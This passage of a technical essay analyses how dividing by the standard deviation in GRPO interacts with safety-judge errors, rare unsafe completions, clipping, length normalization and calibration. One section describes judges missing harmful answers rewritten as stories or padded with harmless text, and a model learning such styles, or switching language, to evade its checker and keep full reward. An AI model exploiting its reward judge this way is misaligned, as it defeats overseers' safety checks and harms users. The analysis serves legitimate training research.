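| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 12% | 47% | 7% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 10% | 36% | 5% |
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 22% | 31% | 4% |

The 12% rate comes from only 6 of 50 responses, so it is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 24%. Plain refusals are probably easier to judge than responses from a set meant for comparing judges, so false flags may be rarer in training. But even with a false-flag rate of 5%, fewer than one in five flags would be correct when q = 1%.

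*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) directly measured how often a flag is right, using 6,642 outputs flagged by a version of StrongREJECT, one of Sabbaghi and colleagues' two judges. The outputs came from attacks on four open models with harmful requests. Human labellers rated 1,437 of them, or 22%, as harmful. (The paper prints 78% beside that count, but it also reports that harmless ratings were the most common, which fits 22%.) Some of the attacks search through thousands of outputs for one that the judge flags, which tends to pick out its mistakes, so the share of correct flags could be higher in ordinary training.

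### How one wrong label distorts a group

A wrong label also changes the advantages of the other completions, because it shifts the group's mean and standard deviation. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyses this effect for mathematics, where faulty reasoning can reach the right answer and sound reasoning can end in a wrong one. The same arithmetic applies to a safety judge's mistakes.

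If a group of eight completions has one unsafe flag and that flag is wrong, all eight are safe and every advantage should be zero. Instead, the flagged completion gets −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each. The absolute errors sum to 5.29.

If the judge flags four of the eight completions in a group, one of them wrongly, the wrongly flagged completion gets an advantage of −1 instead of +0.77. The three unsafe completions get −1 instead of −1.29, and the other four safe ones get +1 instead of +0.77. The absolute errors add up to 3.55. With one wrong flag out of three, the total is 3.74, and with one out of two, it is 4.22. Of these three cases, the error is largest when the flagged and unflagged completions are most unbalanced.

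Shen and colleagues report totals of 5.31 and 3.32, which makes the first 60% larger. They appear to have used the population standard deviation for the first total and the sample standard deviation for the second. When both groups use the same formula, the first total is about 50% larger.

Without the standard-deviation division, changing one label from safe to unsafe in a group of eight moves that completion's mean-centred reward by 7/8 and each of the other seven by 1/8, for a total of 1.75, whatever the other labels are. The greater distortion in unbalanced groups therefore comes entirely from dividing by σ.

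### S-GRPO's remedy

The method that Shen and colleagues propose, S-GRPO (Stable GRPO), keeps the division but multiplies all the advantages in a group by a weight w. They assume that each label is flipped with the same probability f, independently of the others and whether the true reward is 0 or 1. If a share r of the observed rewards is 1, the estimated true share is

t = (r − f) / (1 − 2f),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. They then choose the w that minimizes the expected squared difference between w times the observed advantage and the true advantage. Both advantages have a mean of zero and a variance of one, so the best weight is simply the correlation between them. Leaving out the small constant in the denominators, it equals

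w = (1 − 2f) × √(t(1 − t)) / √(r(1 − r)).

The formula gives these weights for groups of eight:

| Split of labels | f = 2% | f = 10% | f = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 4 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 2 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 7 to 1 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0 |

At f = 10%, the advantage of a lone flagged completion shrinks from −2.65 to −1.11. Its group then counts 35% as much as an evenly split group, compared with 66% under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO. Once f reaches 12.5%, or one in eight, noise alone accounts for the lone label under the formula, so the weight is zero.

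Shen and colleagues tested the method on mathematics only, training on 8,500 problems in groups of eight. When they randomly flipped 10% of the rewards, GRPO learned more slowly than S-GRPO. At 20%, GRPO made no meaningful progress in 100 steps, while S-GRPO kept improving. Without added noise, S-GRPO's average score on four benchmarks was 2.2 to 2.5 percentage points above Dr. GRPO's:

| Model | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | S-GRPO |
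|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 46.3% | 47.3% | 49.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Base | 8.3% | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base | 51.5% | 53.5% | 56.0% |

Only the 1.5-billion-parameter comparison with Dr. GRPO used identical settings. For the other two models, Shen and colleagues took the Dr. GRPO scores from earlier papers. They also averaged the three best checkpoints of each of their own runs, which favors a method whose scores fluctuate.

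The best value of f was 10% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 15% for the 1.5-billion-parameter one. At 15%, S-GRPO ignores every group of eight in which only one label differs from the rest, so it discards true rare failures along with false ones. This may remove little of the training signal in mathematics, where many problems produce more balanced groups. In late safety training it could remove nearly all of it, because at q = 1% and with perfect labels, about 97% of mixed groups contain exactly one unsafe completion.

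A small f has the opposite problem. With f = 2%, S-GRPO keeps 91% of the penalty on a lone flag, even though 69% of flags are wrong at q = 1% with the example judge. The formula puts the true share of unsafe completions at about 11%, based only on the group's eight labels. It doesn't use the model's past failure rate on that prompt, which is the best evidence of whether a lone flag is correct.

### Why a false flag may do little harm

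A falsely flagged completion can have a large advantage and still hardly change the model's tendency to refuse. By the σ identity, the update follows s₊ − s₋, which here is the average gradient of the seven unflagged completions minus the gradient of the flagged one. If all eight are ordinary refusals, s₊ and s₋ largely overlap, and the subtraction cancels the part they share.

The cancellation is exact for any opening words that all eight refusals share. Each of those tokens has the same gradient in every completion, and the advantages that multiply it sum to zero. This assumes that the run doesn't divide by completion length, which would weight the same token differently in long and short answers. After the wordings diverge, the cancellation is only approximate. The remaining update mainly makes the flagged refusal's incidental features less likely, such as an unusual phrase or an extra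 sentence.

These pushes also tend to cancel over many groups. If the judge is equally likely to flag any of eight safe completions by mistake, the average of s₊ − s₋ over the eight possibilities is exactly zero. Random false flags therefore add noise without a consistent direction. In a group with a single flag, dividing by σ triples this noise if the flag is wrong and the useful signal if it is right.

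False flags slow the removal of the last unsafe completions, and dividing by the standard deviation, σ, contributes to this. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that with large groups, the expected gap in advantage between a safe and an unsafe completion is J/σ, where J is the share of unsafe completions the judge flags minus the share of safe ones it flags. With perfect labels, σ shrinks as the model becomes safer, so the gap keeps growing. False flags keep σ from shrinking to zero, which limits the gap. In the paper's simplified model, the unsafe rate after training time t eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² with perfect labels, but only in proportion to 1/t with false flags.

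For the example judge, J is 0.88 and the gap levels off at 6.3 instead of growing without limit. Label errors shrink the gap less in groups of eight, because σ in a mixed group of that size can't fall below 0.331 even when the labels are correct. At q = 1%, the gap for these groups drops only from 2.6 to about 2.2 (calculated from the exact sum over group outcomes).

In this model, noise with a positive J delays learning but doesn't change the final success rate. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that with a KL penalty, noise also lowers the final success rate, because a weaker signal can't move the language model as far from its reference.

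Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that random errors mostly slow training. In one study they cover, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 5% to 72% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 76% with clean rewards. GRPO's failure at 20% noise in Shen and colleagues' test is therefore not a general limit. That test ran for only 100 steps, so the failure may partly reflect slow learning.

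Another study in the survey, on writing code, is more relevant to lone labels. With all the rewards flipped in up to 15% of groups, the best result stayed within 2 points of a clean run, but flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This is probably because flipping one label in a group with identical labels creates a false lone label, while flipping all of them leaves them identical.

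### When the judge dislikes a style

Wrong unsafe labels don't cancel out if the judge keeps flagging the same kind of refusal. Some refusals include safety information, such as which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and a judge may mistake the warning for instructions. Each of these wrong labels trains the model against giving the warning, so their effects add up.

Suppose 10% of refusals contain safety information, and the judge flags a fifth of those but no other refusals. The overall false-flag rate is still 2%. At q = 1%, the judge flags about 2.2 informative refusals for every unsafe completion it catches. The model would probably learn to give shorter, less informative refusals while its measured safety improved.

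Models adapt to labeling errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a checker wrongly rejected answers in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese. Systematic errors like this can do harm even when the average error rate is low.

Errors can also cluster within a group, because completions to the same prompt resemble one another. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) examined 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems from Qwen2.5-1.5B and found a correlation of 0.53 between the checker's errors within a group. By Xin's calculation, eight such answers give as much information about the error rate as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation may be partly because some problems are harder to check than others.

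When labeling errors cluster within groups, fewer all-safe groups contain exactly one false flag. With independent errors and a false-flag rate of 2%, about 14% of all-safe groups would contain exactly one flag. With a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group, a standard model of clustered errors (the beta-binomial) gives 1.7%. More of the false flags would then fall in groups with several flags, so flags in those groups would be less reliable than if errors were independent. Nobody appears to have measured this correlation for safety judges during GRPO training.

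### Missed unsafe completions

If the judge misses the only unsafe completion in a group, every completion is labeled safe and the group produces no update. With the example judge, this happens to 10% of groups with one unsafe completion. With ShieldGemma's measured miss rate, it would happen to half of them.

It is worse when the judge catches one unsafe completion and misses another, because training then reinforces the missed one. In a group of eight where the other six are refusals, the missed completion gets an advantage of +0.38, the same as each refusal. The effect is strongest on prompts the model still usually complies with. If all eight completions are unsafe and the judge misses one, that completion gets +2.65, the same as a lone refusal would. A judge that independently misses 10% of unsafe completions would miss exactly one in 38% of these all-unsafe groups.

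Random misses mostly add noise, but if a judge consistently misses unsafe responses written in a particular style, training rewards the model for using that style. Eiras and colleagues rewrote responses as stories without changing how harmful people found them. The HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose from 12% to 36%, and WildGuard's rose from 2% to 12%. Adding harmless text before and after a harmful answer made WildGuard miss every unsafe response. A model that learned to make such changes during training could keep giving harmful answers and earn the full reward.

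### Does the advantage keep its sign?

A judge's error does the most damage when it reverses the sign of an advantage, because training then reinforces what it should suppress, or the reverse. For graded scores with random, normally distributed errors, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, give the probability that a completion one standard deviation from the group mean gets the right sign:

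Φ(√SNR / √(1 − 1/G)).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and SNR is the variance of the true scores within the group divided by the variance of the judge's errors. If the two variances are equal and G = 8, an answer one standard deviation from the mean has an 86% probability of getting an advantage with the right sign. Under the same conditions, a truly unsafe answer among seven equal refusals lies 2.65 standard deviations from the mean and gets the right sign 99.8% of the time, while each refusal gets it only 66% of the time. Dividing by σ does not change these probabilities.

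Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimate the reliability of each sign from the reward model itself. Many reward models convert a completion into a list of numbers, its features, and compute the score as a weighted sum of them. The researchers calculate the smallest change to the weights that would reverse the sign of a completion's advantage. This "certified radius" is

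Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖,

where A is the mean-centred advantage, h the completion's features and h̄ their average over the group. Their method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is a tolerance set from the radii in each batch. A completion with a large radius keeps nearly all of its advantage. One with a radius below ε has its advantage reversed, because the method doesn't stop the multiplier at zero.

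When only one completion in a group is flagged, SignCert-PO is more selective than S-GRPO, which gives every completion in the group the same weight. Because the score is a weighted sum of a completion's features, the radius Δ depends on the direction in which those features differ from the average, not on how far. If a flagged refusal differs from the other completions mostly in ways that hardly affect the score, its radius is small and the method reduces its penalty. But if the judge has firmly learned to treat safety information as harmful, the radius would be large and the mistaken penalty would remain.

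Ono and colleagues tested the method on summarization and instruction following, starting from Dr. GRPO's advantages. In most settings it scored higher than the alternatives, including Dr. GRPO, on a separate reward model that stood in for true quality. They did not test it on rare unsafe completions, and it requires access to the judge's internal features.

### A second judge for lone flags

A trainer who knows the judge's average error rates still can't tell which flags are false. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tested a correction that subtracts one constant from every reward and divides the result by another. In mathematics experiments with random errors added at known rates, the correction brought results close to those with clean rewards. But if a trainer applies it before GRPO's normalization, mean-centring removes the first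 constant and dividing by σ cancels the second. Gupta and Joshi note that the correction therefore has to come after normalization.

A trainer can instead send each lone flagged completion to a second judge. If the second judge clears it, the group becomes unanimous and produces no update. If each judge catches 90% of unsafe completions and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones, and their errors are independent, a confirmed flag is right 95% of the time at q = 1%, compared with 31% for a single flag. About 19% of groups would need the check, for one completion each, so the number of judgements would rise by about 2%. But the two judges together would catch only 81% of lone unsafe completions.

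TinyV, a method in Gupta and Joshi's survey, does something similar in mathematics. It runs a small model only when a rule-based checker rejects an answer. TinyV raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per training step.

The calculation for safety depends heavily on the two judges making different mistakes. If the second judge repeats half of the first one's false flags, a confirmed flag at q = 1% is right only 45% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives reason to expect such overlap. It compared four judges and found that when three mislabelled an output, the fourth usually did too. For several kinds of harmful request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong.

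## Can one large negative advantage destabilize the model?

Suppose now that seven completions are refusals and the eighth is correctly labelled unsafe, with a GRPO advantage of −2.65. Training should make the unsafe completion less likely. But a model's probabilities sum to one, so other completions must gain the probability it loses, and a large update could also disturb behaviour unrelated to the request.

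### Where the probability goes

The model assigns each possible next token a logit, a score that it converts into a probability. If it samples a token with probability πₛ in a completion with advantage A, one update changes the logits in proportion to

- A × (1 − πₛ) for the sampled token
- −A × πᵥ for every other token v, where πᵥ is its probability.

When the advantage A is negative, the sampled token's logit falls and all the others rise, with the most likely of them rising most. The table shows this for two models, one that mostly refuses and one that mostly complies, when training penalizes "Sure" in a vocabulary of three opening words. The step is much larger than in real training so that the changes are visible.

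| Next token | Refusing model, before | After | Complying model, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 80% | 90.2% | 10% | 8.2% |
| "Here" | 15% | 8.8% | 60% | 80.8% |
| "Sure" (penalized) | 5% | 1.0% | 30% | 11.0% |

In the refusing model, "Sorry" gains all the probability that the penalized opening loses. The logit of "Here" also rises, but by less than the logit of "Sorry", so "Here" becomes less likely. In the complying model, the same penalty makes a refusal less likely, because the most likely alternative to one unsafe opening is another unsafe opening.

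However, GRPO applies the penalty alongside the refusals' positive advantages. If all seven refusals open with "Sorry" and the unsafe answer opens with "Sure", all eight advantages act on the same next-token distribution. Because the advantages sum to zero, their effects on the logits of unsampled words cancel. The logit of "Sorry" rises, that of "Sure" falls, and that of an unsampled word like "Here" doesn't change. Dividing by completion length makes this cancellation inexact. After the first word, the unsafe answer continues in a context that no refusal shares, so only the penalty acts there. The most likely alternatives at those positions are often other ways of continuing the harmful answer.

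### Training on wrong answers alone

If penalties were harmful in themselves, a model trained on nothing else should deteriorate quickly. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested this on 7,500 mathematics problems with eight attempts at each. In one run they gave every wrong answer −1 and ignored the right ones, and in another they did the reverse. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test set:

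| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% |

Penalties alone produced about 95% of GRPO's gain on a single attempt and preserved the variety that the other methods partly lost. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to penalties moving probability to alternatives that are already plausible under the model. They add that the factor 1 − πₛ protects ordinary grammar, because a word's probability barely changes when it is already close to 1, even if the word appears in a wrong answer.

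The benefit didn't last in the runs that trained only on wrong answers, where performance declined noticeably after hundreds of steps. Performance did not decline in the runs that also reinforced right answers at a tenth of the weight.

Yu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they kept GRPO's negative advantages and divided the positive ones by ten. The model solved more problems than under ordinary GRPO, especially when it was allowed many attempts. But its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, kept rising, and the number of problems it never solved jumped late in training. They suggest that confident wrong answers had displaced right ones, much as "Here" displaces "Sorry" in the complying model.

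In both experiments, penalties persistently outweighed rewards, whereas GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group. Zhu and colleagues also turned off normalization for these runs, so no single answer received a penalty larger than 1. The experiments therefore show the effect of many moderate penalties rather than one large one.

### Penalties that pull down good answers

Penalizing a bad answer can also lower the probability of good answers that resemble it. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren et al., 2025) isolated this effect by giving a model one GRPO update on a single math problem, measuring how the log-probability of the correct answers changed, and resetting the model before the next problem. The experiment used three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and groups of eight completions.

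On some problems the correct answers hardly became more likely, and on others they became less likely. When the researchers set all negative advantages to zero, the likelihood of correct answers usually rose much more, several times as much on many problems. The worst cases tended to involve wrong answers that were nearly right, or that had the right result in the wrong format. According to their analysis, penalizing a token hurts correct answers more when the model's internal state at that token is closer to its state while writing a correct answer.

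Yet removing the penalties from negative advantages lowered GRPO's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 41.1% to 39.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Deng and colleagues instead reduced the penalty only on the tokens most likely to hurt correct answers, which gave 41.9%. Their largest gain, from 33.9% to 36.3% on a 3-billion-parameter model, is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes almost entirely from one small benchmark, where the score rose from 35.0% to 47.5%. Two of the other four scores fell.

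On this account, penalizing an unsafe answer that complies from its first word should do little damage to refusals, because the answer has little in common with them. Penalizing an answer that opens like a refusal and then gives the instructions is riskier.

Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Deng and colleagues tested refusals. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) did, but with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on fixed pairs of a preferred and a dispreferred answer. It reports that training two models solely to refuse unsafe prompts made them refuse less. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals, so lowering the probability of the dispreferred one also lowered the probability of the similar, preferred one. In a smaller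 test with "No" as the preferred answer and "Never" as the dispreferred one, the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

This is a serious warning about penalizing refusals, which GRPO does when the judge wrongly flags one. It is weaker evidence about penalizing a correctly labelled unsafe answer, because the good and bad completions then differ in whether they are safe. GRPO also keeps sampling new completions, so if the model began to comply more often, the new groups would contain more unsafe answers for training to penalize. DPO lacks this correction because it trains on fixed pairs.

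### Pushes on unlikely tokens

A rare unsafe answer usually contains at least one token to which the model gave a low probability, often where it starts to comply. By the logit formula, the push on a token is proportional to 0.99 if its probability is 1%, and to 0.05 if its probability is 95%. This differs from Zhu and colleagues' formula, which has an additional factor of πₛ that would make the push on rare tokens small. They differentiate the probability itself, while GRPO differentiates its ratio to the probability at sampling, which cancels that factor at the first update.

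Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* that the size of the gradient from a single token lies between two multiples of 1 − π, where π is the token's probability. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles, updating only tokens with a probability below 0.25 changed the probabilities of the most likely tokens more than updating the most likely tokens themselves did. In an ordinary update, the effect of unlikely tokens was so large that slightly fewer than half of the tokens with a positive advantage and a probability above 0.75 became more likely.

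One of the proposed remedies multiplies each token's advantage by απ + (1 − α), where π is the token's probability and α is between 0 and 1. It improved a 3-billion-parameter model's puzzle performance by 35.9% relative to GRPO, but raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score by only about one percentage point. At α = 0.3, the value used for the puzzles, it reduces the penalty on a token with a probability of 1% by about 30% and barely changes the penalty on a token at 95%. The drawback for a rare unsafe answer is that the remedy weakens the penalty most where the answer departs from a refusal. Yang and colleagues, too, tested only puzzles and mathematics.

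*A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) argues against damping such penalties. In its experiments, restricting negative updates on low-probability tokens increased entropy and drove training towards collapse. Its explanation is that penalizing an unlikely token normally lowers entropy, as happens in the refusing model when "Sure" loses probability, whereas reinforcing one raises it. This result may be compatible with that of Yang and colleagues, who damp positive and negative updates alike. Damping only the negative updates leaves nothing to offset the entropy that the positive ones add. A trainer worried about the −2.65 therefore has reason to be wary of shrinking the penalty alone.

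### What limits the step

Ratio clipping is GRPO's built-in limit. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability at sampling, and let the permitted range be 0.8 to 1.2. For a negative advantage, the behaviour depends on which way the ratio has moved:

- Below 0.8, the token has already become at least 20% less likely, and clipping stops pushing it down.
- Above 1.2, the token has become more likely despite the penalty. Clipping has no effect, and the term in the objective is ρA, which has no lower bound. At ρ = 10 and A = −2.65 it equals −26.5.

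A penalized token can become more likely if the trainer makes several updates on one batch and the other completions raise its probability, or if an older version of the model produced the samples. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2019) added a second limit, called dual clipping, to handle older samples, because its agent for the video game *Honor of Kings* was trained on samples from many versions of the agent. Dual clipping keeps the term for a negative advantage A from falling below cA, where c is a constant greater than 1. With c = 3, the unsafe answer's term can't fall below −7.95.

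The limit works by removing the gradient once ρ exceeds c. A token from an unsafe answer that has become more than three times as likely would then get no downward push until the next batch. That is a reasonable tradeoff for stability if such cases are rare, but it suspends the penalty just when the model is moving in the wrong direction. There is little direct evidence for dual clipping. *Honor of Kings Arena* (2022) compared it with standard PPO in the same game and found it slightly better.

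At the first update on a fresh batch, every ratio is 1, so neither kind of clipping has any effect, however large the advantage is. Rad and colleagues also calculate that when steps are small compared with the permitted range, clipping doesn't change the average direction or speed of GRPO's training to a first approximation. Clipping also doesn't limit the total change over a run, because each batch starts again from a ratio of 1. If ten successive batches each lower a token's probability by 20%, it falls to about 11% of its original value.

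Repeated penalties on old completions appear more dangerous than a single large one. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) examined training that reuses old completions with a very loose clipping range, from 0 to 5. Before training collapsed, tokens with negative advantages had become far less likely than when the model sampled them. The paper uses such tokens as a warning sign and masks later updates to prevent the collapse. With the usual range, clipping would have stopped the penalties on these tokens much earlier.

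Most trainers also limit the size of the whole update with gradient-norm clipping. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) defines this as rescaling the gradient before it reaches the optimizer so that its length doesn't exceed a threshold. The rescaling shrinks every group's contribution by the same factor. Suppose one group contributes a gradient of length 10 and all the other groups together contribute one of length 1 in an unrelated direction. Their sum has a length of about 10.05. With a threshold of 1, clipping prevents a huge step by shrinking both parts about tenfold, but the single group still makes up nearly the whole step, and the other groups contribute only a tenth of what they would have without clipping. How often a rare unsafe answer produces such a large gradient has to be measured. In a group of eight with one unsafe answer, dividing by σ raises the group's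 weight by only about half relative to an evenly split group.

Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, further limits the effect of a large advantage. It keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If every gradient in a run triples, the numerator and denominator both triple, and the step stays the same. Tripling an unsafe answer's advantage therefore matters only through its group's weight relative to the other groups. Rescaling all the advantages uniformly still affects gradient clipping and the relative strength of the KL penalty, because the clipping threshold and the penalty don't scale with the advantages.

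With common Adam settings (decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999), even an enormous gradient spike moves a weight by little more than three times the learning rate at that step. But the spike stays in Adam's running average of squared gradients for around a thousand steps and makes later steps smaller. A gradient 100 times the usual size initially cuts later ordinary steps to about 30% of their normal size. One extreme group is therefore more likely to slow learning for a while than to destabilize the model in a single step, unless the learning rate is already too high.

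### Long unsafe answers and short refusals

These calculations use one advantage per completion, but GRPO applies it to every token in that completion, and unsafe answers are often much longer than refusals. Suppose the unsafe answer has 1,000 tokens and each of the seven refusals has 50.

GRPO divides each completion's contribution by its length. Each of the unsafe answer's 1,000 tokens gets a weight of −2.65/1,000, for a total of −2.65. Each of the refusals' 350 tokens gets +0.38/50, for a total of +2.65. The two totals are equal in size, as they are when counting by completion.

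Dr. GRPO drops both this division and the division by σ. Each token of the unsafe answer then has a weight of −0.875, and each token of a refusal has a weight of +0.125. The table gives the totals, omitting constants that apply to both sides.

| Method | Unsafe answer's total | Refusals' total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −2.65 | +2.65 | 1 |
| GRPO without the length division | −2,646 | +132 | 20 |
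| Dr. GRPO | −875 | +43.75 | 20 |

The ratio of 20 is the ratio of the lengths, 1,000 to 50, and the middle row shows that removing σ does not affect it. Total token weight is only a rough guide to the size of the gradient, because predictable tokens contribute little and the gradients from different tokens partly cancel. But however those gradients combine, dropping the length division multiplies the strength of the unsafe side relative to the refusals by 20, provided that the unsafe completions are all the same length as each other and so are the refusals.

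Length also affects the whole group's total token weight. Under GRPO, the group with the unsafe answer has 66% of the weight of an evenly split group of 300-token answers to a harmless prompt. Under Dr. GRPO, it would have 44% if all completions were equally long, but with these lengths it has 77%. Switching to Dr. GRPO to reduce the influence of rare unsafe answers could therefore increase it.

A common variant keeps σ but divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead of by each completion's length. Deng and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both write their objective this way. The group with one long unsafe answer has a total weight of 2,778 over 1,350 tokens, or 2.06 per token, so it counts about twice as much as an evenly split group, which has 1 per token at any length. If the trainer divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch instead, only the total weights matter.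 An evenly split group with 300-token answers has a total weight of 2,400, so the group with the unsafe answer counts about 16% more.

This kind of imbalance has accompanied collapse in at least one setting. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) examined models trained with GRPO to use a search engine over several turns, whose language sometimes degenerates. Negative advantages outweighed positive ones for almost all of training. GRPO's advantages sum to zero across completions, so the imbalance probably appears when they are summed over tokens, for instance because failed searches run longer. The imbalance may be a symptom of the failing runs as well as a cause.

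One drawback of GRPO's length division is that it favours long unsafe answers over short ones. A 1,000-token unsafe answer gets only a twentieth of the penalty per token that a 50-token one gets. Liu and colleagues criticized the same effect for long wrong answers in mathematics. Removing only the division by σ doesn't fix this, but it avoids the twentyfold shift towards the unsafe side. Either division can be removed without the other, so a trainer should decide on each separately.

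Reasoning traces make the lengths more similar. If every completion begins with 500 tokens of reasoning, the unsafe answer has 1,500 tokens and each refusal has 550, so the ratio under Dr. GRPO falls from 20 to 2.7. With 2,000 tokens of reasoning, it falls to about 1.5. A model that reasons at length before refusing but only briefly before complying could produce refusals longer than its unsafe answers, and Dr. GRPO would then give the refusals the larger total.

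## What have training runs with and without the division shown?

To show what dividing by σ does to a trained model, a comparison must change only the divisor. The best-known comparison, between GRPO and Dr. GRPO, changes two things at once. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, on mathematics questions with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Completions grew longer under both algorithms as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had almost stopped improving, while Dr. GRPO limited their length and produced much shorter wrong answers on the test sets. Liu and colleagues report that accuracy held up. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model also wrote increasingly long answers under GRPO, and Dr. GRPO again limited the growth.

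No run in this comparison removes only one of the two divisions, and removing the length division would be enough to explain the shorter wrong answers. The result therefore provides almost no evidence about the effect of dividing by σ, except that removing this division did not obviously reduce accuracy.

The headline result for Dr. GRPO is even weaker evidence about the divisor. It compares models trained with different recipes, so even a solid lead could not be attributed to removing the divisor. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO averaged 51.4% over five benchmarks, compared with 48.0% for PRIME-Zero-7B, the best comparable model from another group. That lead comes entirely from AIME 2024, which has only 30 competition problems. The Dr. GRPO model solved 13 of them (43.3%) and PRIME-Zero-7B solved 5. On the other four benchmarks, PRIME-Zero-7B is ahead, by 55.9% to 53.5%.

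Cleaner comparisons on mathematics and tool use mostly favour keeping the division. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, dividing by the standard deviation raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by two to four points, but the results for a 7-billion-parameter model were inconsistent. In the *GDPO* experiments, a model trained without the division never learned the required output format. The clearest result against the division comes from forecasting.

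### Forecasts of chance events

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to state the probability of experimental results, which may depend partly on chance, unlike the correctness of a mathematics answer. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to what happened. A 70% forecast earns log 0.7 (−0.36) if the event happens and log 0.3 (−1.20) if it doesn't. A model that maximizes this reward on average should report the true probability.

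The first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own rate of positive answers, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The model was a table of adjustable scores that produced a single token, a probability from 1% to 99%. In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, predicted whether reducing the activity of a given gene would strongly change a pattern of gene expression in human cells. The correct answers came from a large laboratory screen, and the test used genes that the model had not seen in training.

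Bereket and Leskovec measured calibration error by sorting the forecasts into ten bins and averaging the gap between forecast probability and actual frequency. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of 0.

| Training | Calibration error, artificial questions | Calibration error, gene experiment | Accuracy, artificial questions | Accuracy, gene experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 75% | 67% |
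| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 75% | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 75% | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 75% | 67% |

On the artificial questions, the model trained with GRPO forecast 99% for every category with a true rate above one half and 1% for every category below it. This should produce an error of about 0.24, since the true rates above one half average about 75%. Accuracy hardly changed because it depends only on whether a forecast is above or below 50%, so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the overconfidence.

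This comparison isolates the effect of dividing by σ. Length normalization can't explain the difference, because the artificial forecasts are one token long and none of the runs in the gene experiment divided by completion length. Clipping wasn't responsible either, since GRPO's error on the artificial questions stayed at 0.239 with one or ten updates per batch and with loose or very tight clipping.

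The choice of checkpoint in the gene experiment put GRPO at a disadvantage. Bereket and Leskovec compared all four methods at the same training step, which was the best-scoring checkpoint for each of the other three. GRPO's validation reward had begun to fall early in training, so an earlier checkpoint would probably have looked better. The choice is reasonable for their purpose, which was to see where training was heading.

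### Why the division makes forecasts extreme

All the completions in a group forecast the same event, so the spread of their rewards depends on whether it happened. Suppose that an event has a true probability of 70%, and that half of the forecasts in a group are 70% and half are 90%. A 90% forecast scores 0.25 more than a 70% forecast if the event happens and 1.10 less if it doesn't. The table shows the 90% forecast's advantage in each case.

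| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the division | +0.13 | −0.55 | −0.08 |
| With the division | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

Mean-centring alone favours the correct forecast of 70%. Dividing by the standard deviation reverses this, because it makes a small gain and a large loss the same size, so only their frequencies matter. For the same reason, a penalty of 10 has the same effect as a penalty of 1 when a group contains one unsafe answer among equally scored refusals.

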